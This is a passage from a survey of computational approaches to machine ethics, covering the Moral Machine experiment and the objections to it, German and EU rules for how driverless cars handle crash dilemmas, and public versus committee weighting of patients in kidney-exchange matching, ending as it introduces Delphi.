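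Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, tried to do without rules altogether. Some philosophers, notably Jonathan Dancy, deny that morality rests on general principles, and Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without them. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) describes a small network that classifies situations in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case may include motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and consequences, such as saving many innocent people. The network receives the description phrase by phrase, builds a representation in 24 internal units, and outputs 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible.

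Guarini was more interested in how the network arranged its 326 training and test cases internally than in its verdicts. In one case, which stood for abortion after rape, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which also spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to. But its internal representation of the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, because many permissible cases shared the same motive and consequences. He suggested that something similar might happen in people who oppose abortion after rape and then change their minds when they hear a persuasive analogy.

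This result about similarity is interesting, but it supports Dancy only partly, because Guarini could still interpret the network as giving features a general tendency to count for or against an action, even though nobody wrote rules for it. The network would be useless as a moral adviser because it cannot give reasons, and Guarini himself described it as "toy-like". It is the kind of program Moor thought worth building for what people can learn from it about ethics, so its absence from practice is not a failure.

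### What it costs to enter a case

The three sentences of Victor's story state none of the six reasons Truth-Teller was given for and against telling the client. Whoever encoded the story had to work out that honesty might earn Victor some goodwill, that silence might benefit him, and that the client could be harmed, and so did much of the moral thinking before the program ran. MoralDM's builders had software that converted simplified English into logic, but Blass and Forbus still had to edit the results by hand, for example to record that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die.

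Rule-based programs have the same problem, but a case-based program also needs descriptions of all the earlier cases in the same vocabulary. Its library has to keep growing for it to handle new problems. Engineering ethics has an unusually large supply of past cases, and even there the board has issued only about nine opinions a year since 1954. Most people who face a moral problem at work have no board whose past decisions they could consult.

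Whoever builds the case library also chooses the features by which cases are compared. METHAD, a prototype adviser on clinical ethics that Meier and colleagues published in 2022, learned from textbook cases, but its designers chose principlism over casuistry. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* lists casuistry among the practical methods that clinical ethicists developed because they could not spend every day debating moral theory. Principlism, the approach of the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, balances doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. The designers chose it largely for the technical reason that these factors are common to all types of case and are easy to turn into machine-readable values. That makes training possible, but it also makes METHAD similar to MedEthEx, and a detail that fits none of the principles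 has no obvious way to influence the advice. Textbook cases also hide some of the difficulty, because an author has usually picked out the relevant facts already.

Large language models have now greatly reduced the work of transcription, which was SIROCCO's largest burden. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) presents ProEthica, a system that uses these models to convert published ethics opinions into structured cases with nine kinds of component, including roles, obligations and actions. ProEthica recovered more of the precedents that expert boards had cited than a method that compared the opinions' text, and evaluators with engineering training found its analyses helpful. SIROCCO's central idea therefore still seems sound more than twenty years later. However, people still help choose the features. Rauch fixed the nine kinds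 of component in advance, and people review the vocabulary that the language models use to describe each case.

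## Why did the Moral Machine not become a rule for cars?

Most of the programs described so far took their correct answers from ethicists, professional boards or textbooks, but the Moral Machine took its answers from anyone who visited a website. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several universities launched it in June 2016 to find out what people thought a driverless car should do if it could not avoid killing somebody. Millions of people responded, but German and European regulators later forbade some of the choices visitors usually made.

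### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine website showed each visitor two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash, side by side (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). In one example, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors had to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the outcomes. They had no option to say that it should make no difference who the people were.

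The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters: human or pet, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and high or low in social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the car had to swerve to save them, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session, two for each character factor and one completely random. Since there were about 26 million possible dilemmas, hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

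To separate the factors, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect for each. This is the probability that people spare characters with a given attribute, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varied. For age, the effect was 0.49 in favour of the young. Sparing one group meant killing the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1, which means visitors spared the young in about three out of four of these choices.

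Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Nearly half a million visitors gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed any preference.

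Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar patterns across the nine factors, which produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker.
- The Southern cluster consisted of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had stronger preferences for the young, for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

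Moral Machine participants in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between high-status and low-status characters when choosing whom to spare. Participants in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers.

The 39.61 million decisions came from people who found the site themselves, often because it had spread online. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the sample might not match any country's population, but thought it was probably close to the internet-connected people most likely to use driverless cars early. However, a rule for those cars also affects everyone who has to cross the road in front of them.

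### From a preference to a rule

The survey measured which of two certain outcomes its visitors preferred. It did not measure whether they thought a car should take age or status into account at all, or whether they would accept a rule based on other people's answers. Awad and colleagues were mostly careful about this. They told policymakers not to treat the data as decisive and said that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. They hoped governments would organise wider consultations.

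They also encouraged a more ambitious reading. Their manuscript's subtitle described a "Path to Universal Machine Ethics", and in the discussion they looked forward to machines that would "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community had settled them. Other researchers used the answers to build a voting system for such dilemmas. The Outline reported that a team at Duke University thought this kind of crowd-trained system was promising and might turn out morally better than any individual human.

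*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) criticizes deriving a general rule from individual choices. It calls this approach "methodological individualism" and argues that it is never the right way to approach social phenomena. This claim is probably too strong, since elections also add up individual choices. But voters know they are voting, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine were playing what its designers called a "serious game".

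### When people could choose equality

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, psychologists at the University of North Carolina, suspected that the lack of a third option had produced some of the Moral Machine's results. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) reports three studies. The first had 2,352 participants, in samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain. It asked about each factor in a separate question instead of using drawings that mixed several factors. For example, about half the participants had to choose between programming cars to kill men and save women and doing the reverse. The rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

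When forced to choose, 87.7% of participants saved women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. Equal treatment was also the most common answer on every other factor except the number of lives. The new sample and simpler questions do not explain the difference, because the forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results.

One possible explanation was that the third option did not mention killing. The second study therefore described a car that would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In the third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also considered their personal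 features.

In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, the Moral Machine team made three points. Visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on other grounds, and if millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. Wording also mattered: one could describe the same equal treatment as killing children and elderly people "indiscriminately", which sounds much worse. Even the more neutral wording of the second study had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. (Whether people give the same answer when nothing in the question changes is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

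For their third point, the team used unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment, and 585,531 people moved at least one. As in the dilemmas, they strongly favoured humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was equal treatment. The two measures clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. The team suggested that the dilemmas might have revealed an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on.

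The sliders are weaker evidence about age than they appear. Each started at an estimate based on the visitor's answers, not at the midpoint, so someone who had mostly saved children had to move the slider to register a preference for equality. The team found the same pattern among people who had moved the relevant slider, which partly addresses this concern, but these people were self-selected and had just made 13 forced choices. In Bigman and Gray's first study, about 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

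The two teams therefore disagree mainly about age. Both sets of evidence suggest that people want equal treatment regardless of sex, fitness or status when they are given that option, so a rule that favoured women, athletes or executives would be unfair and would misrepresent public opinion.

### Rare crashes, uncertain outcomes and popular prejudice

Critics also doubted that such dilemmas had much to do with driving. The Moral Machine is a version of the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A car would face this choice only if it were travelling too fast near a crossing, its brakes failed, it had no other way to stop, and the pedestrians stayed where they were. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accepted that this might be extremely rare, but replied that a single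 such crash could badly damage public trust and that the dilemma was an extreme form of something common.

One example is a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Giving one more room leaves less for the other, and over millions of miles these small adjustments affect who dies. Suppose conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, and two programs for driverless cars would each reduce the total to 20 deaths.

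| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 |

Program A prevents about 80% of passenger deaths and 75% of cyclist deaths. Program B prevents nearly all passenger deaths but only 5% of cyclist deaths. Choosing between them means deciding how to divide risk between passengers and cyclists. Goodall had similarly argued in 2014 that any action that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, including crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room.

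This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks driverless cars raise no moral questions, but it defends the survey poorly, because respondents to the Moral Machine never chose between programs like A and B. They showed a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers when somebody was certain to die, which does not determine how much extra risk passengers should bear to protect cyclists. Awad and colleagues conceded that their data did not solve the statistical problem, though they thought the data could be a useful starting point for studying it.

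The Moral Machine's scenarios also leave out uncertainty. They specify who is a child, who is elderly and who will die. A real car's sensors may not distinguish a child from a short adult, and its software may not be able to predict whether a collision would be fatal. The team defended simple scenarios on the grounds that they show the effect of each factor, whereas a realistic crash would support conclusions only about crashes very like it. That is a sound reason for designing an experiment this way, but a programmer would still need to know whether, say, a 10% risk of killing a child is worse than a 15% risk of killing an adult. Answering that from the survey would require a further assumption about how people weigh probabilities.

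Better data would not answer the more basic objection that popular prejudice should not be made policy. Bigman and Gray imagined a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. Awad and colleagues agreed that experts, not a referendum, should settle these questions, but argued that experts still need to know public opinion so that they can accommodate it, use it to break a tie, or prepare to explain why they rejected it. If a government refuses to give children priority, for instance, it should expect a backlash the first time a driverless car sacrifices a child. This is a reasonable use for a survey, but it treats the results as advice to whoever writes the rule.

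### What the regulators decided

A German ethics commission published 20 rules for self-driving cars in June 2017, more than a year before the Moral Machine paper appeared. The country's transport minister had appointed the commission, which first met in September 2016. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the country's main motoring club and consumer federation. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and it heard from outside experts before publishing the rules.

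The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote that in unavoidable accidents, "any distinction based on personal features" such as age or gender "is strictly prohibited". It gave human life priority over animals and property. It allowed that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", but prohibited offsetting victims against one another.

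The commission addressed the apparent contradiction between these two positions by arguing that a program written in advance can reduce everybody's risk equally, before anyone knows who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. But deliberately killing one identifiable person to save several others would treat that person as a mere instrument, which Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled out in a 2006 judgment on aviation security. The members reached no consensus on cases where several people were already in imminent danger and the car could save only some of them.

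The commission was also sceptical about programming such decisions at all. It held that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the specific situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, so engineers could not program it in a way that was beyond ethical question. It wanted them to focus on preventing such situations, with better brakes and sensors, defensive driving and, where necessary, limits on where the cars could go.

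Germany passed its law on autonomous driving in the summer of 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes it as putting the country ahead of the rest of the world in regulating self-driving cars, and also refers to its "(non-)regulation of moral dilemmas". He traces the influence of the trolley problem on the commission whose report prepared the way for the law. As of May 2026, the road traffic law, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale"). The passage does not specify whether the car should save the larger group, so the question that divided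 the commission is still open.

Jean-François Bonnefon, a co-author of the Moral Machine study, chaired an expert group that advised the European Commission. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), did not recommend any ranking of victims. The group treated dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management". They argued that it is hard to identify the exact moment when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma, and that it may be unlawful to let a car actively choose whom to hit. They therefore considered a car's behaviour in a crash acceptable by default if it had followed the proper principles throughout the events leading up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

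Those principles include a fair distribution of risk. Researchers would compare the harm each category of road user suffers with the time it spends on the road. If cyclists suffered far more than their share, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, as long as this did not increase the total harm to anyone else. Program A is clearly better than Program B on this approach, because Program B leaves cyclists almost as badly off as before.

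The report also allows extra caution around children because they behave less predictably. A car may therefore slow down sooner for a child than for an adult, although nobody has decided that the child's life is worth more. This might partly satisfy the public's wish to protect children without programming the car to hit an elderly person instead.

The EU's binding rules followed in 2022, in a regulation on approving fully automated vehicles. The 2022 text forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" and requires crash-avoidance strategies to take account of road users' vulnerability. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. The table compares the 2022 rules with the two sets of survey results.

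| Choice | Moral Machine | Bigman and Gray, with equality allowed | German and European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or pet | Strongly for humans | Not asked | Human life has priority |
| More lives or fewer | Strongly for more | Save more | Partly open: the German commission accepted general harm reduction, but not offsetting victims |
| Young or old | Strongly for the young | Treat equally | No weighting |
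| Women or men | Weakly for women | Treat equally | No weighting |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Weakly for pedestrians | Treat equally | People outside the car must not come second |

The rules are closer to what people choose when treating everyone equally is an option. The German commission reported before Bigman and Gray had collected any data on this, so the similarity doesn't show that the regulators followed public opinion. The commission based its position on human dignity and constitutional law, so a larger or more representative Moral Machine would probably not have changed its position on age.

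### What driverless cars do with risk

A legal requirement specifies what a car should do, but a company's software may do something different. In 2014, Goodall relied on indirect evidence about Google's car. The company's patent filings suggested that the car predicted how nearby vehicles would behave and tried to avoid likely collisions. He also cited a profile of the Google team, whose engineers were already asking what the car should do if a cat, a deer or a child ran into the road.

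The European regulation requires manufacturers to choose a safety target for a fully automated vehicle and show that the vehicle meets it before they can sell it. The suggested target is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, whoever the victim is. If a fault stops the system from driving safely, the vehicle must stop in the safest place it can reach, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. German law also requires the manufacturer to make a binding declaration that the car meets the law's requirements, including the ban on weighting by personal characteristics.

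The surveys, expert reports and laws discussed above provide no evidence that any driverless service ranks potential victims by age, sex or status. But they record opinions and requirements, so such evidence would be unlikely to appear in them. Companies' safety documents, software and crash data would be more informative, though a safety document that didn't mention a ranking would not prove that the software had none.

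A car could also favour some victims over others without anyone having written a ranking. Goodall pointed out that a car programmed to minimise damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the first is less likely to suffer a costly brain injury. For the same reason, it would choose to hit the car with the better safety rating. Crash records might not reveal such a pattern. The European regulation requires the automated driving system to record the time and place of a collision and the software version, but not how the software had classified the people in front of the car.

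## Can public preferences set priorities in a kidney exchange?

Kidney exchanges regularly have to choose between patients, whereas a driverless car may never have to choose between two lives. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) developed a way for the public to influence these choices. They asked people which characteristics of a patient should count before asking anyone to compare patients, a step that the Moral Machine had skipped. They also built their model into a type of software that exchanges already used, so putting it into practice would take less work than it would for a care robot. Even so, no exchange is known to have adopted their weights. The American national exchange ranks possible matches by a formula that includes moral priorities, but a committee wrote it.

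### How an exchange finds matches

Donors in an exchange usually have the wrong blood type for their own patients, or a tissue type that the patients' antibodies would attack. The standard mathematical model of an exchange is a directed graph. Each patient-donor pair is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A cycle is a closed loop of arrows in which every patient receives a kidney from the previous pair's donor. The operations in a cycle have to happen at the same time, or a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Exchanges therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs.

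A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without having a patient in the pool. The donor paired with that recipient then gives to another patient, and so on. These operations need not be simultaneous. The Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, an American organisation, began the first non-simultaneous chain in 2007, as the economist Alvin Roth (2026) recounts in *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary*. Matt Jones gave the first kidney, and Ron Bunnell was the first bridge donor, someone who donates in a later round of matching.

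No donor can give twice, so the selected cycles and chains must not overlap. Each edge has a weight, and the optimiser looks for the non-overlapping set with the highest total weight. If every weight is 1, that is the set with the most transplants. Once cycles of three pairs are allowed, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Exchanges use integer programming, in which the software marks each possible cycle or chain as selected (1) or rejected (0) and rules out any combination that uses a pair twice. For Freedman and colleagues, an exchange needs a computer because a person could not search through all the combinations, unlike a car, which would need one because a person could not decide fast enough.

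Ties can arise even in a very small pool:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | B | A |

Pair 1 can swap with pair 2 or with pair 3. Pairs 2 and 3 cannot swap with each other, because a type B patient cannot take a type A kidney. Either swap gives two patients a kidney and leaves one type B patient without one. In an ordinary optimiser, the details of the code determine which type B patient gets the kidney. Freedman and colleagues wanted the patients' characteristics to determine this instead.

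### Asking the public

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first survey, 100 people read a short description of the kidney waiting list. They then named four characteristics that a country's allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped any that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility. A category was eligible if participants listed it more often as something to take into account than as something to leave out.

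Age came first, with 80 mentions for and 10 against. Aspects of health that people are thought to control, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 for, 5 against), and other aspects of health unrelated to kidney disease came third (44 for, 9 against). Having dependents received far fewer mentions in favor (18 for, 5 against), so the researchers kept only the first three.

This standard was low enough that criminal record would also have met it, with nine mentions for and four against, even though most people hadn't brought it up. Freedman and colleagues pointed out that an open question measures what comes to mind, and that more people might have approved of using criminal records if asked directly. The instructions also made age more likely to come up by giving it as an example.

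The second survey used only two values for each characteristic. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible profiles and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs, choosing which patient should receive a single kidney. Half of them saw the two patients in each pair with their positions on the screen swapped, in case position affected the answers.

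The participants took seven minutes on average, including the time to read the instructions, so they spent at most about 15 seconds on each choice. The fastest finished in a minute and a half. Like visitors to the Moral Machine, they had to pick somebody in every case, although the objection is weaker here because other members of the public had proposed the characteristics. Another problem is that both surveys described a waiting list, not an exchange. Each patient in an exchange brings a donor whose kidney will help somebody else, and participants, if told this, might have thought it gave all the patients an equal claim.

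### From choices to scores

To turn 8,092 choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile *i* has a positive score *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a participant prefers *i* to *j* is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the top score can be set at 1.

They illustrated this with three imaginary patients, with 100 people comparing each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. If a has a score of 1.00, the best fit gives b about 0.57 and c about 0.40. These scores come close to the original results:

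| Comparison | Survey | Model |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 63% | 1.00 / 1.57 ≈ 64% |
| a over c | 72% | 1.00 / 1.40 ≈ 71% |
| b over c | 58% | 0.57 / 0.97 ≈ 59% |

The fit is not exact because two adjustable scores have to account for three results. In this model, the odds of a beating c equal the odds of a beating b multiplied by the odds of b beating c. The first odds are 63 to 37, or about 1.70, and the second are 58 to 42, or about 1.38. The odds of a beating c should then be about 2.35, or a probability of 70%, but the survey result was 72%. Fitting the scores spreads this discrepancy over all three comparisons.

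The real survey produced the following scores. "Chosen" is the share of a profile's comparisons that it won.

| Patient | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
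| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

(Freedman and colleagues also list scores estimated from the three characteristics separately, but these appear to be out of line with their profiles, and the simulations did not use them.)

Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than skin cancer did. Age mattered a great deal, but a 70-year-old with neither disadvantage still ranked above a 30-year-old with both.

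The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more important they think it is to save that patient. If everybody thought one patient slightly more deserving, they would all choose that patient, and the gap in scores would be enormous. The top score is more than four times the second, but Freedman and colleagues warned against concluding that saving the first patient is four times as important.

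Putting the scores straight into the optimiser could make it choose a transplant for one patient over transplants for seven others, which is a good reason not to do it. One patient with the top profile would count for 1.000, while one patient from each of the other seven profiles would together count for only 0.483. Nobody in the survey had endorsed this trade-off, because every question was about one kidney and two patients.

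The researchers solved the matching problem twice to keep public preferences from reducing the number of patients matched in a round. The first run gives every edge a weight of 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second run picks the solution with the highest total score among those that match at least that many patients. Public preferences therefore affect who gets a kidney only when several solutions match the maximum number of patients.

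### What the scores changed

Freedman and colleagues compared this algorithm with the ordinary one in 20 simulations of five years each. Pairs joined and left the pool every day. Each proposed match had a 50% chance of going ahead, because real matches often fail when a medical problem is found late or a surgeon refuses the organ.

Both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs. The ordinary one matched patients with every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched those with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. So a rule that only breaks ties can greatly change an individual patient's chance of a match.

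Nearly all of the change affected pairs with a type O patient, a type AB donor, or both. Type O patients can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and type AB donors can give one only to a type AB patient, so these pairs have few possible partners. Among them, the new algorithm matched those with high scores much more often and those with low scores much less often. Other pairs found matches at roughly the same high rates as before.

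The size of the scores hardly mattered. In another experiment, the researchers kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with equally spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, and the results were very similar. This makes sense if most ties are like the three-pair example, where one patient gets a kidney instead of another and any scores in the same order would give the same answer. Size can matter when a tie involves two patients on each side. For example, helping the top and bottom profiles has a higher total than helping the second and third under the original scores (1.003 to 0.339), but a lower one under the equally spaced scores (1.993 to 1.997). The simulations suggest that such cases have little influence overall.

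An exchange would therefore need only a ranking of patients from the public, which should be easier to obtain than precise weights. It would still have to decide whose ranking to use, since people disagree. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, proposed sampling from the range of people's preferences instead of fixing one set of weights. The original model is a prototype on the four-rung ladder. Researchers measured its effects on patients in simulations, but nobody asked doctors, patients or the public whether they agreed with its matches.

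### The committee's formula

Freedman and colleagues wrote that the weights in working exchanges are often opaque and that committees set them ad hoc. Their example was the national exchange run by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for transplants in the United States. According to OPTN (2023), the exchange has operated since 2010. Its optimiser gives every possible match 100 points, adds points for certain characteristics, and selects the set of exchanges with the highest total. The exchange therefore routinely uses a computational model of moral decision-making, although nobody seems to have described it that way.

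The network revised the points in 2015, and Woodbury and Stewart explained why in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*. More than half of the patients in the pool had antibodies against at least 80% of donors. The old formula gave all of them the same 125 extra points, even though a patient compatible with 20% of donors is far easier to match than one compatible with 2%. The formula also ignored blood type. Hospitals made the problem worse by keeping their easily matched pairs for internal swaps and sending the difficult ones to the national pool.

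A subcommittee began work in 2013 with technical advisers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers at UNOS, the organisation that ran the system, reran 136 past rounds of matching under 24 sets of points. One set guaranteed that any possible match within the same hospital would go ahead, which might have encouraged hospitals to enter more pairs. That set cut the total number of matches by 4.3%, so the subcommittee chose a modest bonus instead.

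The most important change was a sliding scale for antibodies, rising from 0 to 2,000 points. In the reruns, it increased matches for the hardest-to-match group from 22 to 35 and reduced total matches by about 1%. Freedman and colleagues' rule would have forbidden this trade-off. The committee accepted it, partly because other simulations suggested that helping hard-to-match patients sooner would produce more matches in the long run. It also accepted that children might get slightly fewer matches, though the apparent drop came mostly from one child who appeared in several rounds.

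As in the academic simulations, changing the number of points made little difference in the reruns. Scales that gave the hardest-to-match patients 1,000 or more than 10,000 points had almost the same effects as the one that gave them 2,000. Woodbury and Stewart explained that points cannot create compatible donors and can only affect which solution the optimiser chooses when it has more than one.

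The improvement in fairness was small. The committee measured inequality as the standard deviation in the chance of a match across 86 types of pair. This was 7.41 with no points, 7.02 under the old formula and 6.89 under a close approximation of the new one.

After two months of public comment, the board approved the new points in December 2015. The same vote covered several other items, including the minutes of the board's previous meeting (OPTN, 2015). The points took effect on 24 October 2019, once the programming was finished. UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* described the changes to hospitals as "behind-the-scenes" and not visible to users.

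Some of the numbers can fairly be called "ad hoc". For example, a match between a patient and donor whose blood samples had already passed a compatibility test gets 75 points, because that is what a moderately sensitised patient gets. It is less fair to call them "opaque", since the network published the whole table along with the tests and reasons behind it. Transparency also affected which method the subcommittee chose. It had considered a design by John Dickerson, later one of Freedman's co-authors, and Tuomas Sandholm, who wrote the exchange's optimiser, in which software would have learned the points from data to achieve goals set by the committee. The subcommittee put this off because it needed more time to weigh the benefits and drawbacks, and because it did not yet know how to explain in a written policy how the system would rank patients.

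### Two answers to different questions

OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) lists the points in full, and they have very little in common with the surveyed scores.

| Characteristic | Surveyed scores | American points from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 ranks above 70 | 100 if under 18 at registration, nothing for adults |
| Drinking before diagnosis | Rare ranks above heavy | None |
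| Skin cancer in remission | Counts against the patient | None |
| Antibodies against donors | Not included | Up to 2,000 |
| Patient's blood type | Not included | Up to 100, for type O |
| Paired donor's blood type | Not included | Up to 500, for type AB |
| Has donated an organ before | Not included | 150 |
| Time in the exchange | Not included | 0.07 a day |
| Donor gave a kidney, but the patient never received one | Not included | 1,000,000 |

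The committee's points for blood type favour type O patients and those with type AB donors. The surveyed scores also change these patients' chances the most, but one system can raise a patient's priority while the other lowers it. For example, a 70-year-old former heavy drinker with type O blood, skin cancer in remission and a type AB donor gets 600 extra points for blood type under the committee's formula but ranks last in the surveyed scores.

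Survey participants and the committee reached different answers because they considered different questions. Participants chose which of two strangers should get a kidney, so they had to judge which one deserved it more or would benefit more. The committee mostly asked which patients the exchange was likely to leave out. The survey could not have produced the committee's answer, because the researchers had removed medical compatibility from the list of characteristics and few members of the public know that type O patients are hard to match.

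Some of the committee's points do express moral ideas the public would recognise. People who have already donated an organ get extra points, children get as many points as an adult earns in nearly four years of waiting, and patients whose donor gave a kidney but who did not receive one in return go ahead of almost everyone. As of June 2015 there had been no such patient in the national exchange, but the committee wanted hospitals and patients to know that a remedy existed.

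The committee also had to consider whether hospitals could supply the data. It removed a small penalty for weak antibodies partly because hospitals recorded them inconsistently. Data on drinking before diagnosis would probably be worse, since it would come largely from patients, who would have a strong reason to understate how much they drank.

### Why the surveyed weights stayed in a simulation

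Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights. A real exchange would need more than two values for age, and the people making the judgements would need expert advice, for instance on the outlook for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. Paid online workers might not represent the general population, and patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should also have a say. The researchers were unsure of the right mix, because medical training does not obviously help anyone decide whether having small children should count. They added that leaving race out of the profiles did not rule out subtler bias.

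None of these is a technical obstacle, and they said so. The existing software can take the scores, and the exact numbers hardly matter. They lacked a process that would give someone the right to choose the characteristics and the ranking. The committee had such a process, which is probably the main reason its rougher numbers are used for real transplants.

Freedman and colleagues ran their surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, after the board had voted, and published the results in 2020, after the new points had taken effect. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, lists rule changes from roughly 2021 to November 2025 in its *Policies*. The list includes changes to the exchange's rules on consent, match offers, waiting time and blood-type matching, but none to the priority points. As far as the record shows, the network's exchange has never had to decide whether to use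 surveyed weights, so it can't be said to have rejected them. The list does not cover exchanges in other countries or the separate American ones, which set their own priorities.

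## What did Delphi show about learning ethics from crowd judgements?

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi, a neural network, online in October 2021. Whereas the kidney-exchange surveys covered three patient characteristics, Delphi accepted any situation described in a line of English. It was the first widely seen system to take moral questions in ordinary language. Users did not have to score harm and autonomy or translate a case into formal notation, which had been the main burden of using MedEthEx and SIROCCO.

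In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described their aim as descriptive ethics, which means predicting how people judge a situation rather than working out what is right. They doubted that a few general rules could cover everyday life. For instance, killing a bear is wrong, but killing one to save your child is acceptable, and killing one to please your child is not. Delphi gave the expected answer in all three cases.

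### A textbook of 1.7 million examples

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combined five existing collections of moral judgements made by crowd workers. The situations in the largest collection, Social Chemistry, came from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a set of very short stories. Crowd workers wrote rules of thumb about them, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. The other collections added brief moral stories, clear cases of right and wrong, offensive social media posts, and pairs of actions to rank.

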